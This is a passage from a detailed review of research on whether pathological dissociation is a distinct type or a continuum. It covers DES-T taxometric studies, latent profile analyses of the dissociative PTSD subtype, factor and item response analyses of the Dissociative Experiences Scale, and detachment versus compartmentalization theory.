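MAMBAC gives an estimate for each pair of items, and these estimates formed a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0.33. Single items seemed too unreliable for MAXSLOPE, so the researchers randomly split the eight items into two sets of four, added up the answers within each set and plotted one total against the other. They did this 200 times. The estimates averaged 0.37, and half of them lay between 0.28 and 0.40.

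For MAXCOV, they sorted people by their total score on the six items outside each pair and judged that all 28 curves favoured a taxon. The peak of the averaged curve gave a DES-T cutoff, and 37% of the sample scored at or above it.

Waller and colleagues treat the agreement between their three estimates (0.33, 0.37 and 0.37) as corroboration, but estimates can also agree when the underlying trait is a continuum. They also ran all three procedures on the same sample used to select the items, so the agreement is not a replication in a new sample.

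The estimates are still informative because they are well below one half, amounting to between 150 and 170 people in a sample of 456. At least a quarter of the patients with MPD must therefore fall outside the taxon, even if no control belongs to it. Waller and colleagues suggest that several of these patients had the wrong diagnosis, which is plausible because clinicians often misdiagnose dissociative disorders. The low estimates also mean that the procedures did more than reproduce the two groups the researchers had put in. But the taxon, if it exists, is not the same thing as MPD.

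To calculate the membership probabilities, the researchers ran another 168 MAXCOV analyses. Each item was the sorting variable in 21 of them, and they used the median of its 21 cutoffs in the calculation. The probabilities clustered visibly near 0 and 1, as expected if there is a taxon, although the formula tends to push them toward those extremes.

Waller and colleagues also considered whether dissociation might be a continuum, with their sample drawn from its two ends. People at each end might give nearly the same answers. Answers that don't vary can't rise and fall together, so the items would be unrelated within each group even without a taxon, and the curves could look as if there were one.

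They tested this by rescaling every item to have a variance of 1 in the whole sample, then comparing how much people varied within each group. Among taxon members, the variances of the eight items ranged from 0.49 to 1.65, and three exceeded 1. The argument is that if dissociation were a continuum, the answers of people who differed this much should have been correlated, and the procedures would not have produced taxonic curves.

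In the complement, the variances ranged from only 0.05 to 0.35. Waller and colleagues reply that the DES measures how often experiences occur, so "never" is a true zero rather than the lowest option on a badly designed scale. They are probably right that most controls don't have these experiences. But genuine zeros skew the items as much as artificial ones would, and skewed items can distort taxometric curves. The variance test is therefore good evidence about the taxon members but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

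### Scores in the eleven groups

Waller and colleagues predicted that the DES-T, which was designed to measure only pathological dissociation, would produce lower scores than the full DES in groups where such symptoms are not central. They also predicted that people within those groups would differ less on the DES-T. Nine of the 11 groups were not used to choose the items, so this is a fairer test than the analyses of the combined sample.

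| Group | Typical DES-T score | Spread | DES-T score as a share of the full DES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without a diagnosis | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12% |
| College students aged 18 to 22 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 22% |
| Neurological disorders | 2.8 | 3.7 | 40% |
| Anxiety disorders | 4.0 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Affective (mood) disorders | 5.4 | 6.5 | 51% |
| Other psychiatric disorders | 6.2 | 7.9 | 46% |
| Eating disorders | 8.7 | 10.2 | 67% |
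| Schizophrenia | 12.5 | 13.9 | 73% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 23.2 | 19.5 | 76% |
| Dissociative disorders other than MPD | 24.2 | 20.4 | 83% |
| MPD | 41.6 | 21.3 | 93% |

Both predictions held, most strikingly for the students, who scored higher than patients with anxiety disorders on the full DES but only about half as high on the DES-T. This supports separating the two kinds of experience, because a young person's high DES total apparently comes mostly from absorption and similar items.

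Healthy people's lower scores on the DES-T are weaker evidence for a distinct type. The DES-T items describe rarer and more severe experiences than the rest of the Dissociative Experiences Scale, so healthy people would score lower on them than on the full scale even if dissociation were a single continuum.

Answers to individual items seem to support a distinct type. The typical answer to nearly every item was 0 in eight of the eleven groups, all except the three with dissociative disorders or PTSD. Even patients with schizophrenia typically answered 0 to the item about voices. Item 22 was the main exception, with a typical answer of 23.7 among patients with eating disorders.

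The zeros don't quite justify Waller and colleagues' conclusion that most people in these eight groups never have pathological dissociative experiences. In schizophrenia, a typical DES-T score of 12.5 means the eight answers add up to about 100, so the typical patient reports some such experience, even though no single one is typical. The conclusion is much better supported for the adults without a diagnosis, who average less than 1 out of 100.

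Patients with PTSD were harder to classify. They scored about as high on the DES-T as patients with dissociative disorders other than MPD, but only around half as high as those with MPD. These scores could mean that the patients were milder cases of the same type, or that the group was a mixture of members and non-members. Waller and colleagues ran a taxometric analysis of the two diagnoses together to find out, but it was inconclusive, and they considered the sample of 116 PTSD patients too small.

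Waller and colleagues were more willing to speculate about why a class might exist. In the studies they cite, between 85% and 98% of patients with MPD reported traumatic events, but only a small fraction of maltreated children develop the disorder. They suggest that extreme, repeated trauma during a particular period of development might stop a child from forming a normal autobiographical memory. Such a process could have a threshold, which would explain why the outcome is a class rather than a matter of degree. They also argue that a patient who leaves the class should do so abruptly. The clinical reports they cite include some patients whose alters merged all at once and others whose alters merged in stages, so the reports provide little evidence either way.

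### From the clinic to the general population

Waller and the psychiatrist Colin Ross estimated in *The Prevalence and Biometric Structure of Pathological Dissociation in the General Population* (1997) that 3.3% of the general population belongs to the taxon. They applied taxometric procedures to DES answers from a general population sample, rather than one selected so that half its members had MPD. The article also includes a twin study of the causes of pathological dissociation.

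If the estimate is right, about one person in thirty belongs to the taxon, far more than the rarity of MPD diagnoses would suggest. Using ordinary adults also partly answers the objection about extreme samples, since they include people at every level of dissociation.

The difficulty is that any realistic sample would contain few taxon members. *Dissociative experiences in the general population*, for example, describes a survey of 1,055 randomly chosen adults in Winnipeg, a large sample for this field. At a base rate of 3.3%, that sample would contain about 35 taxon members, fewer than Ruscio and Wang recommend. A prevalence estimate based on so few people could easily be far off, and the 3.3% figure depends on the assumption that the taxon exists.

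Researchers have nevertheless used the DES-T to sort individuals, and by this stage they were no longer testing the taxon itself. *Trauma and Dissociation in China* describes the eight items as a way to decide whether someone belongs to the taxon. It adds that members report experiences that non-members don't, such as failing to recognise themselves in a mirror. The mirror question is on the full DES but not the DES-T.

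### What a group average hides

Putnam and colleagues (1996), in *Patterns of Dissociation in Clinical and Nonclinical Samples*, examined what a high average DES score indicates about the people in a diagnostic group, without using taxometric curves.

A group of 100 patients could average 30 on a dissociation scale because all of them score close to 30, or because 40 score 63 and the other 60 score 8. If a second group of 100 has 20 patients who score 63 and 80 who score 8, its average is only 19, even though its high scorers are just as dissociative as the 40 in the first group.

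Putnam and colleagues found that diagnostic groups look more like mixtures, with averages that reflect the share of high scorers in each group. Armour, Karstoft and Richardson summarise the finding for PTSD in *The co-occurrence of PTSD and dissociation*, reporting that a small proportion of highly dissociative patients accounted for the raised average and that dissociation was not spread evenly across the sample.

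This is what we would expect if pathological dissociation were a distinct type. A diagnostic group would have a higher average score because it contained more members of the taxon, not because every patient in it was somewhat more dissociative. A distinct type would also explain why scores varied so widely among PTSD patients in Waller and colleagues' data.

But many continuous quantities behave the same way. The average wealth of a town depends heavily on how many very rich people live there, and no natural boundary separates the rich from everyone else. Putnam and colleagues showed that averages describe dissociation in a diagnostic group poorly. To show that the high scorers are a separate class, researchers would have to establish that a real boundary exists below them.

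### Vietnam veterans

Waelde, Silvern and Fairbank (2005) looked for that boundary in *A Taxometric Investigation of Dissociation in Vietnam Veterans*. They gave the DES to 316 male veterans who had lived through trauma, some with PTSD and some without, and analysed the answers with three taxometric procedures. They concluded that a dissociative taxon existed and included 32% of the veterans with PTSD.

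This is probably the most useful result for proponents of a distinct type after the original study. The veterans were not a mixture of MPD patients and healthy controls, so the taxon can't be a by-product of combining those two groups. The analysis by Waller and colleagues had also been inconclusive for people like these veterans.

Dorahy and van der Hart (2015), in *DSM–5's Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Dissociative Symptoms*, report that about 80% of the taxon's members had PTSD. The rest did not, so the taxon is not just another name for the disorder. Members also had more severe PTSD symptoms, more often had dysthymia (long-lasting low mood), and scored higher on every part of the DES, including absorption. The higher absorption scores show that the two kinds of dissociation tend to occur in the same people. This is compatible with the theory, since someone can belong to a class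 and also be high on a trait.

The result only partly fits the 1996 scores. Suppose a third of PTSD patients belong to the taxon and score about 42 on the DES-T, like patients with MPD. For the whole group to average 23, the other two thirds would need to average about 14. This calculation is crude because it combines two different samples, but 14 is far above the score of 0.7 in healthy adults. Either patients outside the taxon also have a fair number of pathological experiences, or the taxon is larger among PTSD patients in treatment than among these veterans. The sample of 316 people is also barely above the recommended minimum, even without considering how many of them belonged to the taxon.

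### The dissociative subtype of PTSD

The idea that only some people with PTSD dissociate has gained more acceptance in psychiatry than the DES taxon has. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association added a dissociative subtype of PTSD to its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. To qualify, a person must meet all the criteria for PTSD and also have depersonalization or derealization.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for scores rather than yes-or-no answers.

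Wolf, Miller and colleagues (2012) used the method on 492 veterans and their partners. Clinicians had interviewed everyone about PTSD symptoms, depersonalization, derealization and reduced awareness of their surroundings. Three classes emerged:

- 253 people had few PTSD symptoms, and only 6% of them met the criteria for the disorder.
- 209 people had many PTSD symptoms but little dissociation, and 80% met the criteria.
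- 30 people had many symptoms of both kinds, and again 80% met the criteria.

Depersonalization and derealization were only weakly correlated with the other symptoms. If dissociation were simply a result of severe PTSD, the group of 209 should have had more of it. The group of 30 also reported more flashbacks and more sexual abuse, both as children and as adults, than the larger group.

Other researchers have repeated the analysis. Wolf, Lunney and colleagues (2012) studied men and women with PTSD separately, using a clinical interview for the men and a questionnaire for the women. Steuwe and colleagues (2012) studied civilians, many of whom had suffered childhood abuse. Armour and colleagues used clinical records of Canadian veterans seeking treatment. *Dissociation and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2013) reports three classes, one of them dissociative, among 541 college students who had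 experienced trauma. *Latent profile analysis and principal axis factoring of the DSM-5 dissociative subtype* used the newer DSM-5 symptom list.

| Study | People | Classes | Share in a dissociative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, Miller and colleagues | 492 veterans and partners | 3 | 6% |
| Wolf, Lunney and colleagues (men) | 360 veterans with PTSD | 3 | 16% |
| Wolf, Lunney and colleagues (women) | 284 veterans and serving soldiers with PTSD | 3 | 30% |
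| Steuwe and colleagues | 134 civilians with PTSD, 90% of them women | 3 | 25% |
| Armour and colleagues | 432 veterans seeking treatment, 64% of them with PTSD | 5 | 13.7% |
| *Latent profile analysis and principal axis factoring* | About 560 people | 5 | 10.2% severe, 22.6% moderate |

Studies have found a dissociative class among veterans, civilians and students, using several different measures. This replication is impressive, but the models used in these studies assume that classes exist, so finding some is not evidence that they have real boundaries.

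Latent profile analysis can divide a continuum into classes, and this is probably why it repeatedly finds moderate and severe classes of PTSD. *Taxometric Investigation of PTSD* applied MAXEIG, MAMBAC and L-Mode, which can support either a taxon or a continuum, to two national samples of women (2,684 and 3,033 people) and one of 3,775 adolescents. Every analysis indicated a continuum.

The dissociative class has a better claim to be distinct, because its members differ in which symptoms they have and not only in how many. Cutting one scale of PTSD severity into pieces would not produce this pattern, but combining two scales would. If depersonalization is a separate continuum, only loosely tied to PTSD and close to zero for most people, a few patients will be high on both, and the model will put them in a class. The study using the DSM-5 symptoms found a moderate dissociative class of 126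 people as well as a severe one of 57, which looks more like a gradient than a boundary.

Brain imaging gives the subtype some independent support. Dorahy and van der Hart review a series of studies in which Ruth Lanius and colleagues exposed PTSD patients to detailed reminders of their trauma. About 70% relived the event, while the other 30% became detached from it and reported more depersonalization and derealization. Medial prefrontal areas, which help regulate emotion, were less active than usual in the patients who relived the trauma and more active than usual in those who became detached. These opposite reactions are hard to explain as different degrees of the same response. However, comparing the average activity of the two groups can't show how many patients have reactions in between.

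Researchers have had less success finding other characteristics that distinguish members of the dissociative class. Armour and colleagues compared them with veterans who had equally severe PTSD but little dissociation, and found that none of sex, marital status, five kinds of trauma, depression or anxiety predicted class membership. This is a problem under the standard that *Assessing the structure and meaningfulness of the dissociative subtype of PTSD* takes from Dalenberg and colleagues, which requires a subtype to have a clear definition, a distinct structure or biology, and some meaningful consequence. Other studies did find differences, mostly more childhood abuse in the dissociative class. Armour's sample of Canadian veterans was also 94% men, which made it poorly suited to detecting any effect of sex.

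Estimates of how many PTSD patients have the subtype also depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Stein and colleagues (2013) surveyed 25,018 people in 16 countries and counted anyone with PTSD as having the subtype if they reported at least one of three dissociative symptoms "sometimes" or "often", which gave a rate of 14.4%. In *Dissociative Subtype of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in US Military Veterans* (2026), 58.7% of veterans with PTSD screened positive, after weighting to make the sample representative. Both studies used a symptom cutoff rather than fitting a model of classes. Different populations could explain some of the fourfold difference, but its size suggests that nobody has yet found a natural boundary that would give consistent estimates across measures.

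Even if the subtype is real, it may not be the taxon that Waller and colleagues described. The subtype is defined by depersonalization and derealization alone, while the DES-T also covers amnesia, voices and altered identity. Steuwe and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the two defining symptoms and total DES scores. Dorahy and van der Hart accept that there are two types of PTSD but object to calling only one of them "dissociative". They argue that flashbacks and amnesia are also dissociative, and that patients in the supposedly non-dissociative group have both.

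## The case for a continuum

The Dissociative Experiences Scale began as a measure of a continuum, and Waller and colleagues, two of whom designed it, describe it that way. Its scoring suits that purpose because an answer of 40 counts the same whether the item is about being absorbed in a film or being unable to remember an afternoon.

A scale built on the assumption of a continuum can't confirm that one exists, because anyone who answers its 28 questions with percentages gets a score between 0 and 100. But the continuum view makes three testable predictions. If patients with DID have more of what everyone has a little of, their experiences should occur together in the same patterns as other people's, mild and severe items should reflect the same underlying tendency, and taxometric curves from real answers should resemble curves from a simulated continuum. Researchers have tested the first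 two predictions in several thousand people. Nobody appears to have published a test of the third for dissociation, although researchers have done so for many other traits.

### The same factors in patients and the public

Ross, Ellason and Anderson (1995), in *A Factor analysis of the dissociative experiences scale (DES)*, analysed the answers of 274 patients with DID and found three factors "virtually identical" to those in an earlier analysis of the general population.

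The factors could easily have differed between people with DID and healthy people. If one alter takes over while another loses time, then amnesia, voices and altered identity might occur together in DID but have little connection in healthy people.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of a taxon, in which items are unrelated among members. Factor analysis of such a class would find no factors. Some of the 274 patients may not have been members, since the 1996 estimates put at least a quarter of patients with MPD outside the taxon. Mixing members with non-members makes items correlate, but it produces one factor, not three. Patients with DID must therefore differ from one another by degree in several respects. Defenders of a taxon can accept this, because a class can have mild and severe members, but taxometric analysis works best when items are unrelated within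 the class.

More recent evidence covers patients between the extremes. Wülfing, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation in focus*, studied 1,260 people from clinical services in London, most of whom had depression or borderline personality disorder. They used exploratory graph analysis, which links two items if their answers are correlated after controlling for all the other items, then looks for clusters in the network. They first found four clusters, but only 63% of 1,000 simulated samples reproduced that arrangement. They then removed seven items that kept switching clusters. The remaining 21 formed the familiar groups of amnesia, absorption, and depersonalization with derealization, and 96% of simulated samples reproduced them.

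Removing items that don't fit makes almost any structure look more stable. One of the seven removed items was the DES-T item about finding oneself in a place with no idea how one got there, which is not a marginal example of dissociation. Still, the remaining items fell into exactly the same groups as in an analysis Carlson and colleagues published in 1991.

The factors are harder to separate in people who are not patients. Stockdale, Gridley and colleagues (2002), in *Confirmatory factor analysis of single- and multiple-factor competing models*, note that earlier research supported three factors in clinical samples. In *Factor structure of the dissociative experiences scale*, an exploratory analysis of answers from female college students suggested only one or two factors. This is probably because few students report amnesia, so answers to the amnesia items vary too little to form a separate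 factor.

One-factor and three-factor models are also more compatible than they sound. Kyte, Suvak and colleagues (2023) analysed answers to an adolescent version of the questionnaire from 1,157 young people in treatment who had experienced trauma. A bifactor model, in which all the items share one general factor and smaller groups of items also share narrower factors, fitted best.

The continuum view doesn't depend on how many scales are needed to describe dissociation. People can differ by degree on three scales as easily as on one, provided none has a break in it.

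### Items and people on one line

Researchers can use item response theory to examine more closely whether mild and severe items measure the same tendency. It places people and answers on a single line. A person's position shows how strongly they tend to dissociate, and each possible answer has a threshold, the position at which a person is as likely as not to answer at least that high. Items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the probability of answering at least that high rises around the threshold. The Rasch model is a strict version in which every item has the same discrimination.

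Saggino and colleagues applied a Rasch model to responses from 316 Italians and found that 25 of the 28 items fitted a single dimension. Prisoners answered the items much as other people with the same overall level of dissociation did. The three items that didn't fit concerned forgetting part of a journey, talking aloud to oneself when alone, and feeling that the world is not real. Only the last of these is on the DES-T, so the poor fit was not specific to pathological items.

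Other details of the Italian results fit a continuum less well. If dissociation runs from absorption up to amnesia, common experiences should fall low on the model's scale and rare ones high. But the 25 items all fall between −0.05 and 0.04, a difference that would change the odds of an answer by only about 9%. The respondents also made little use of the higher percentages. Saggino and colleagues concluded that two response options would probably work best for every item, which means that people were treating the questions as close to yes or no. The fine gradations on the form therefore recorded little, though this isn't evidence of two classes.

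*An item response theory analysis of the Dissociative Experiences Scale II* (Ikeda and Urano, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It covers all 28 items and 1,029 Japanese adults from an online research panel, and its model allows discrimination to vary between items. Ikeda and Urano first checked that one dimension dominated the answers by comparing eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each factor accounts for, where 1 is the variation of a single item. The first factor's eigenvalue was 17.96 and the second's was 1.08, a ratio of nearly 17, when their rule required at least 5.

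They then compared the eight DES-T items with the other 20. The table shows positions on the line in standard deviations above the average person.

| Averages from Ikeda and Urano | DES-T items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, from 0 to 100 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Discrimination | 3.55 | 2.84 |
| Threshold for answering 10 or more | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Threshold for answering 50 or more | 1.79 | 1.80 |
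| Threshold for answering 100 | 3.31 | 3.48 |

It takes slightly more dissociation to report any of the DES-T experiences than to report the others, but the difference disappears by an answer of 50. The DES-T item about finding oneself somewhere with no idea how one got there behaves much like an item outside the DES-T about finding a familiar place strange. The item with the highest discrimination, about clothes one doesn't remember putting on, was one that Waller and colleagues had rejected. Ikeda and Urano found no statistical property that set the DES-T items apart from the rest, which counts directly against the 1996 claim that those items measure a different kind of experience.

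The Japanese answers are also hard to reconcile with a rare class whose experiences other people don't share. At least a quarter of the sample answered 10 or more to each of the items about the world seeming unreal, their body not belonging to them, and feeling almost like two people. Only about one person in thirty belongs to the taxon by the 1997 estimate.

Some of those answers may be careless, however. The first survey had no questions to catch inattentive respondents, and Ikeda and Urano removed only people who had answered nothing but 0 and 100. Someone clicking at random reports amnesia as often as absorption. Since most people answer close to zero, a modest number of random clickers would raise the averages for rare experiences and make all 28 items appear to rise and fall together. Ikeda and Urano included attention checks when they surveyed 210 of the same people three and a half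 years later. This time, 5.7% scored 30 or more, compared with 9.5% of the full first sample. Age or chance could also explain the drop.

### Two classes can look like one dimension

The models in these studies assume that everyone falls somewhere on a continuum. They do not allow for two separate classes of people, so they could not have produced evidence for a taxon, whatever answers participants gave. Factor analysis and exploratory graph analysis have the same limitation.

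The check for a dominant dimension can't rule out a taxon, because the difference between members and everyone else can itself produce a dominant dimension. Suppose half the people in a sample belong to a taxon, the two groups differ by two standard deviations on each of 28 items, and the items are unrelated within each group, so that there is no continuum. Any two items then correlate at 0.50 only because the sample mixes the two groups. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 27 × 0.50, or 14.5, and all the others are 0.50. The first is 29 times the second, a larger ratio than the one from Japan. If only one person in ten belongs to the taxon, the ratio is still about 11, more than double what the rule requires.

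A fairer test would compare a single continuum with a factor mixture model, which allows for classes as well as a continuum. Ikeda and Urano fitted only the single continuum. It described the answers very well overall, although five items departed from it by more than chance would readily explain. Three of those five are on the DES-T, but with 28 items tested, this is at most a faint hint of a separate class.

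The DES also can't show whether the continuum extends through the whole population, which its designers assumed it does, because a person with a slight tendency to dissociate and a person with none would give nearly the same answers. Half of the Japanese sample scored below 3 out of 100, and the questionnaire measured people precisely only if they were between about one and three standard deviations above average. Saggino and colleagues likewise found that it works poorly for people with little dissociation.

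The factor and item response studies are therefore mainly evidence about experiences. They make it hard to maintain that the eight DES-T items are distinct from the other 20, but they can't show whether people who score high on those eight items form a distinct type.

### How other proposed types have fared

Taxometric results for other traits give some idea of how much to trust a reported taxon. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens collected 311 findings from 177 articles published or in press by April 2011. The articles reported a taxon in 38.9% of these findings. After adjusting for weaknesses in the methods, Haslam and colleagues estimated that the true rate was 14.0%.

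Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, extended the search to the start of 2020 and collected 502 findings. Of these, 317 had a CCFI, the index that compares real curves with simulated ones. The average CCFI was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which favours a continuum. If values from 0.45 to 0.55 count as ambiguous, 240 findings were dimensional, 53 were taxonic and 24 were ambiguous. The review gives the ratio of dimensional to taxonic findings as five to one, though it is closer to four and a half to one.

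Researchers reported a taxon in 57.8% of findings from studies that didn't use the index, compared with 16.7% from studies that did. Some of the gap could reflect a change in what people studied, but it remained after Haslam and colleagues controlled for subject matter. They report that a dimensional conclusion was 4.88 times more likely with the index. That figure only makes sense as a ratio of odds, since 42% of the findings without the index were already dimensional, and 4.88 times that would exceed 100%.

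| Subject in the review by Haslam and colleagues | Taxonic findings without the CCFI | Taxonic findings with the CCFI | Average CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizotypy | 29 of 33 | 1 of 11 | 0.39 |
| Anxiety disorders, including PTSD | 14 of 27 | 1 of 44 | 0.33 |
| Mood disorders | 9 of 23 | 5 of 25 | 0.39 |
| Personality disorders other than schizotypy | 5 of 8 | 1 of 35 | 0.30 |
| Childhood disorders, including autism | 1 of 9 | 6 of 15 | 0.50 |
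| Other psychopathology, including dissociation | 4 of 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.50 |
| All subjects | 107 of 185 | 53 of 317 | 0.39 |

(The 0.39 in the bottom row is a simple average, while 0.40 is the estimate from the meta-analysis.)

Schizotypy, a personality pattern linked to the risk of schizophrenia, is the most worrying precedent for anyone who believes in a dissociative taxon. Meehl invented the method to find a schizotypy taxon, and for decades this looked like the method's great success, with 29 of 33 findings supporting a taxon. Only one of the 11 findings that used the index did. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree, but they think the evidence now favours a continuum.

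Haslam and colleagues checked in several ways whether the index is biased against rare conditions, and found little sign of it. Results became more dimensional over the years even as samples grew, and larger samples did not give higher CCFIs. For mental disorders, the average CCFI was 0.41 in community samples and 0.40 in clinical ones, where members of a taxon should be much more common.

These checks make a general bias unlikely. They are weaker evidence against bias when a taxon has a base rate near 3%, because an average over depression, anxiety and personality disorders is a poor guide to how the index performs on something that rare. A clinical sample would help only if it included enough patients with severe dissociation, and most psychiatric samples don't.

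The index sometimes favours a category. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* reports an average CCFI of 0.76 for children with autism compared with typically developing children, and 0.35 for the same comparison with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The autism sample combined diagnosed and undiagnosed children, which can itself make a continuum look like a taxon, but the attention-deficit sample did too and its result was still dimensional. Researchers have continued to report continua since the 2020 review, as in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*.

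### Where dissociation stands in the reviews

Haslam and colleagues name six psychological conditions as the most plausible taxa: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Dissociation is not among them. To qualify, a condition needed a CCFI above 0.55 from at least two different research groups, and most of its CCFI findings had to be taxonic. A condition that nobody had studied with the CCFI could not qualify, so dissociation's absence is no evidence against a taxon.

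The review places dissociation under "other psychopathology", together with suicide risk, self-injury and dementia. The average CCFI for that group was 0.504, just above the midpoint, and its confidence interval included 0.5. The review lists only three taxometric studies of dissociation, published in 1996, 1997 and 2005, all before the index was introduced in 2007. The average almost certainly comes entirely from the other conditions and is therefore not evidence about whether dissociation is a taxon or a continuum.

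The same group includes four findings made without the index. All four are taxonic, and at least three must come from the three dissociation studies. All the taxometric evidence for a dissociative type therefore comes from the older work, in which many reported taxa are spurious, according to Haslam and colleagues.

**No taxometric study of dissociation published up to December 2026 appears to report a CCFI, although the index has been available for nearly twenty years.** Neither the dissociative taxon, one of the better-known taxa in psychiatry, nor the continuum view therefore seems to have been tested with it. Supporters of the continuum view can cite dimensional results for other proposed taxa, but not for the DES.

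If dissociation were typical of the other traits studied, a new analysis with the index would have about a one in six chance of favouring a taxon, and the history of schizotypy suggests the chance could be lower. However, dissociation may not be typical. Three quarters of the systematic variation in CCFIs was between articles, so results depended heavily on what each team studied and how. Suicide risk, which belongs to the same mixed group as dissociation, is among the six conditions for which the evidence of a taxon held up.

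Haslam and colleagues also speculate about what the surviving candidates have in common. Apart from autism, they involve specific behaviours or attractions, and several resemble addictions, so self-reinforcing learning might gradually separate some people from everyone else. Amnesia and depersonalization don't obviously fit that description. The childhood trauma threshold that Waller and colleagues proposed would produce a class in a different way. Good evidence for it would justify better odds than one in six, but they offered it only as speculation in their 1996 paper.

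## The view that symptoms differ in kind but people may not

In their usual forms, the type and continuum views both assume that amnesia and depersonalization are expressions of one underlying thing. Holmes, Brown and colleagues (2005) reviewed the evidence in *Are there two qualitatively distinct forms of dissociation?* and argued instead that the severe symptoms are of two kinds. These are detachment, in which a person feels cut off from themselves or the world, and compartmentalization, in which a person loses access to memories or abilities that are still intact.

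Waller and colleagues separated absorption from everything more severe. On this view, the division is among the severe symptoms. It is also a division between kinds of experience, not kinds of people, since anyone might be prone to either kind of experience, to any degree.

### Detachment

Brown (2006), in *Different types of “dissociation” have different psychological mechanisms*, develops the theory that he and his colleagues set out a year earlier. Detachment is an altered state in which people feel separated from their emotions, self, body or surroundings. They describe feeling "spaced out" or seeing the world as flat and lifeless, but they still know what is real. Many people have it mildly when tired, stressed or intoxicated. Depersonalization disorder is the other extreme, in which the feeling is disabling.

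The proposed mechanism is a built-in defence against overwhelming fear. When anxiety rises, the medial prefrontal cortex inhibits the limbic system, which processes emotion, and the body's arousal falls, so someone in danger can act without panicking. The resulting numbness may become chronic if the person interprets it as a sign of mental breakdown, because the anxiety this causes sets off more numbness.

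Some physiological evidence supports this. In one experiment that Brown describes, patients with depersonalization disorder had weaker skin responses (a measure of sweating) than anxious or healthy people to unpleasant stimuli, but not to neutral ones. In another, unpleasant pictures produced less activity than usual in brain areas that respond to emotion and more in a prefrontal area that regulates it. The PTSD patients who became detached during Lanius's scans showed a similar pattern.

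### Compartmentalization

Compartmentalization has four defining features. A person can't deliberately do something they normally could, such as recall an event or move an arm. They can't regain this ability through willpower. The loss is reversible, at least in principle. The affected function still works and still influences what the person thinks, feels and does.

This covers dissociative amnesia, DID and conversion disorder, in which people have symptoms such as paralysis, blindness or seizures without physical damage that would explain them. It also covers similar effects that hypnotic suggestion produces in healthy people, which Brown places at the mild end of a continuum.

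Brown's best example is an experiment by Kuyk, Spinhoven and Van Dyck (1999) on people who couldn't remember their seizures. Some had epilepsy and others had non-epileptic seizures, which Brown classes as compartmentalization. The researchers hypnotised both groups, suggested that the memories would return, and checked anything the patients recalled against independent information. In the non-epileptic group, 85% recovered something about the seizure, but nobody with epilepsy did, presumably because the seizure had stopped the brain from storing anything. Details picked up from witnesses probably don't explain the difference, since both groups were equally able to hear them.

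A single case shows the same pattern in vision. A man with conversion blindness in one eye was asked to pick which of three triangles was oriented differently. He reported seeing nothing but chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Feedback and instructions designed to motivate him improved his score further. Like Lucie with her numbered cards, he was evidently using information he said he didn't have.

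To explain such cases, Brown proposes that the mind selects an interpretation of incoming information, partly from memory, before anything becomes conscious. Sometimes it selects a stored idea that doesn't fit the facts, which he calls a "rogue representation". An idea of blindness can then produce an experience of blindness even though the early stages of vision work normally, and a stored routine for suppressing certain memories can produce amnesia. The person experiences the result as involuntary because the selection precedes deliberate attention.

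Brown describes his extension to DID as speculative. A child may need to stay close to a parent who also hurts them. Keeping the goals of staying close and avoiding harm from becoming active together would reduce the child's anxiety, and over the years each goal could acquire its own memories and habits, until there were separate working selves. Brown adds that how much one self can remember of another presumably depends on how strongly their goals conflict, so even the amnesia between alters would vary by degree.

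The boundary between detachment and compartmentalization is not entirely settled. The 2005 version counted all depersonalization as detachment. A year later, Brown moved the feeling that something else controls one's actions into compartmentalization.

Amnesia is a bigger problem because it can belong to either category. A person who was profoundly detached during an event may never have stored it properly, whereas a person with compartmentalized amnesia has stored it but can't retrieve it. Brown acknowledges that nobody had tested this distinction. A questionnaire can't tell the two apart, since both people would report the same gap in memory.

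### Do the symptoms separate?

Comparisons between patient groups give the theory some support. Brown cites studies in which people with depersonalization disorder had high scores on the depersonalization items of the DES but average scores on the amnesia items. They also rarely had medically unexplained physical symptoms, and depersonalization was fairly uncommon among patients whose main problem was unexplained physical symptoms. If one kind of dissociation turned into the other as it became more severe, we wouldn't expect each to occur without the other.

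Brown also answers the suggestion that the DES factors merely reflect how rare each experience is. Rarity could explain why absorption, which is common, forms its own factor, but it can't easily explain a finding by Bernstein and colleagues (2001). In their general population sample, amnesia and depersonalization formed separate factors although there was no evidence that one was rarer than the other.

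An Italian team tested whether the DES captures the two categories. They gave it to 768 psychiatric patients and 2,403 other people, including students, dermatology patients and airline employees. Twenty clinicians with more than 20 years' experience of dissociative patients read the definitions and labelled each item as compartmentalization, detachment or neither. At least 85% of them agreed on nine compartmentalization items and seven detachment items.

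The researchers found the same three factors in patients and non-patients: compartmentalization, detachment and absorption. Of the 16 items on which the clinicians agreed, 11 fell into the expected factor, which is decent but imperfect support. Two items about finding evidence of things one can't remember doing fell under absorption, although they look like amnesia. Two measures of model fit were good and two were marginal.

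People with dissociative disorders also scored higher than patients with other major psychiatric disorders on all three factors: 34.6 compared with 12.8 for detachment, 19.2 compared with 9.1 for compartmentalization, and 35.7 compared with 19.8 for absorption. Detachment and compartmentalization may have different mechanisms, but they often occur in the same patients.

*On the factor structure of the dissociative experiences scale* found two factors in 320 Italians, 122 of them prison inmates, and interpreted them as detachment and compartmentalization. Saggino and colleagues had found that a single dimension fitted most items in a very similar sample. Studies that find two factors also interpret them differently. One study of 266 female inpatients, listed in Černis and colleagues' compilation of factor analyses, interpreted both factors as detachment, one from a person's own actions and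 the other from the self and the environment.

The London network analysis by Wülfing and colleagues is more recent and better suited to finding clusters. Amnesia formed a separate cluster from depersonalization and derealization, which broadly fits the theory, but the links between the clusters were moderate to strong. Wülfing and colleagues suggest that trauma, difficulty regulating emotion or a general tendency to dissociate might explain these links.

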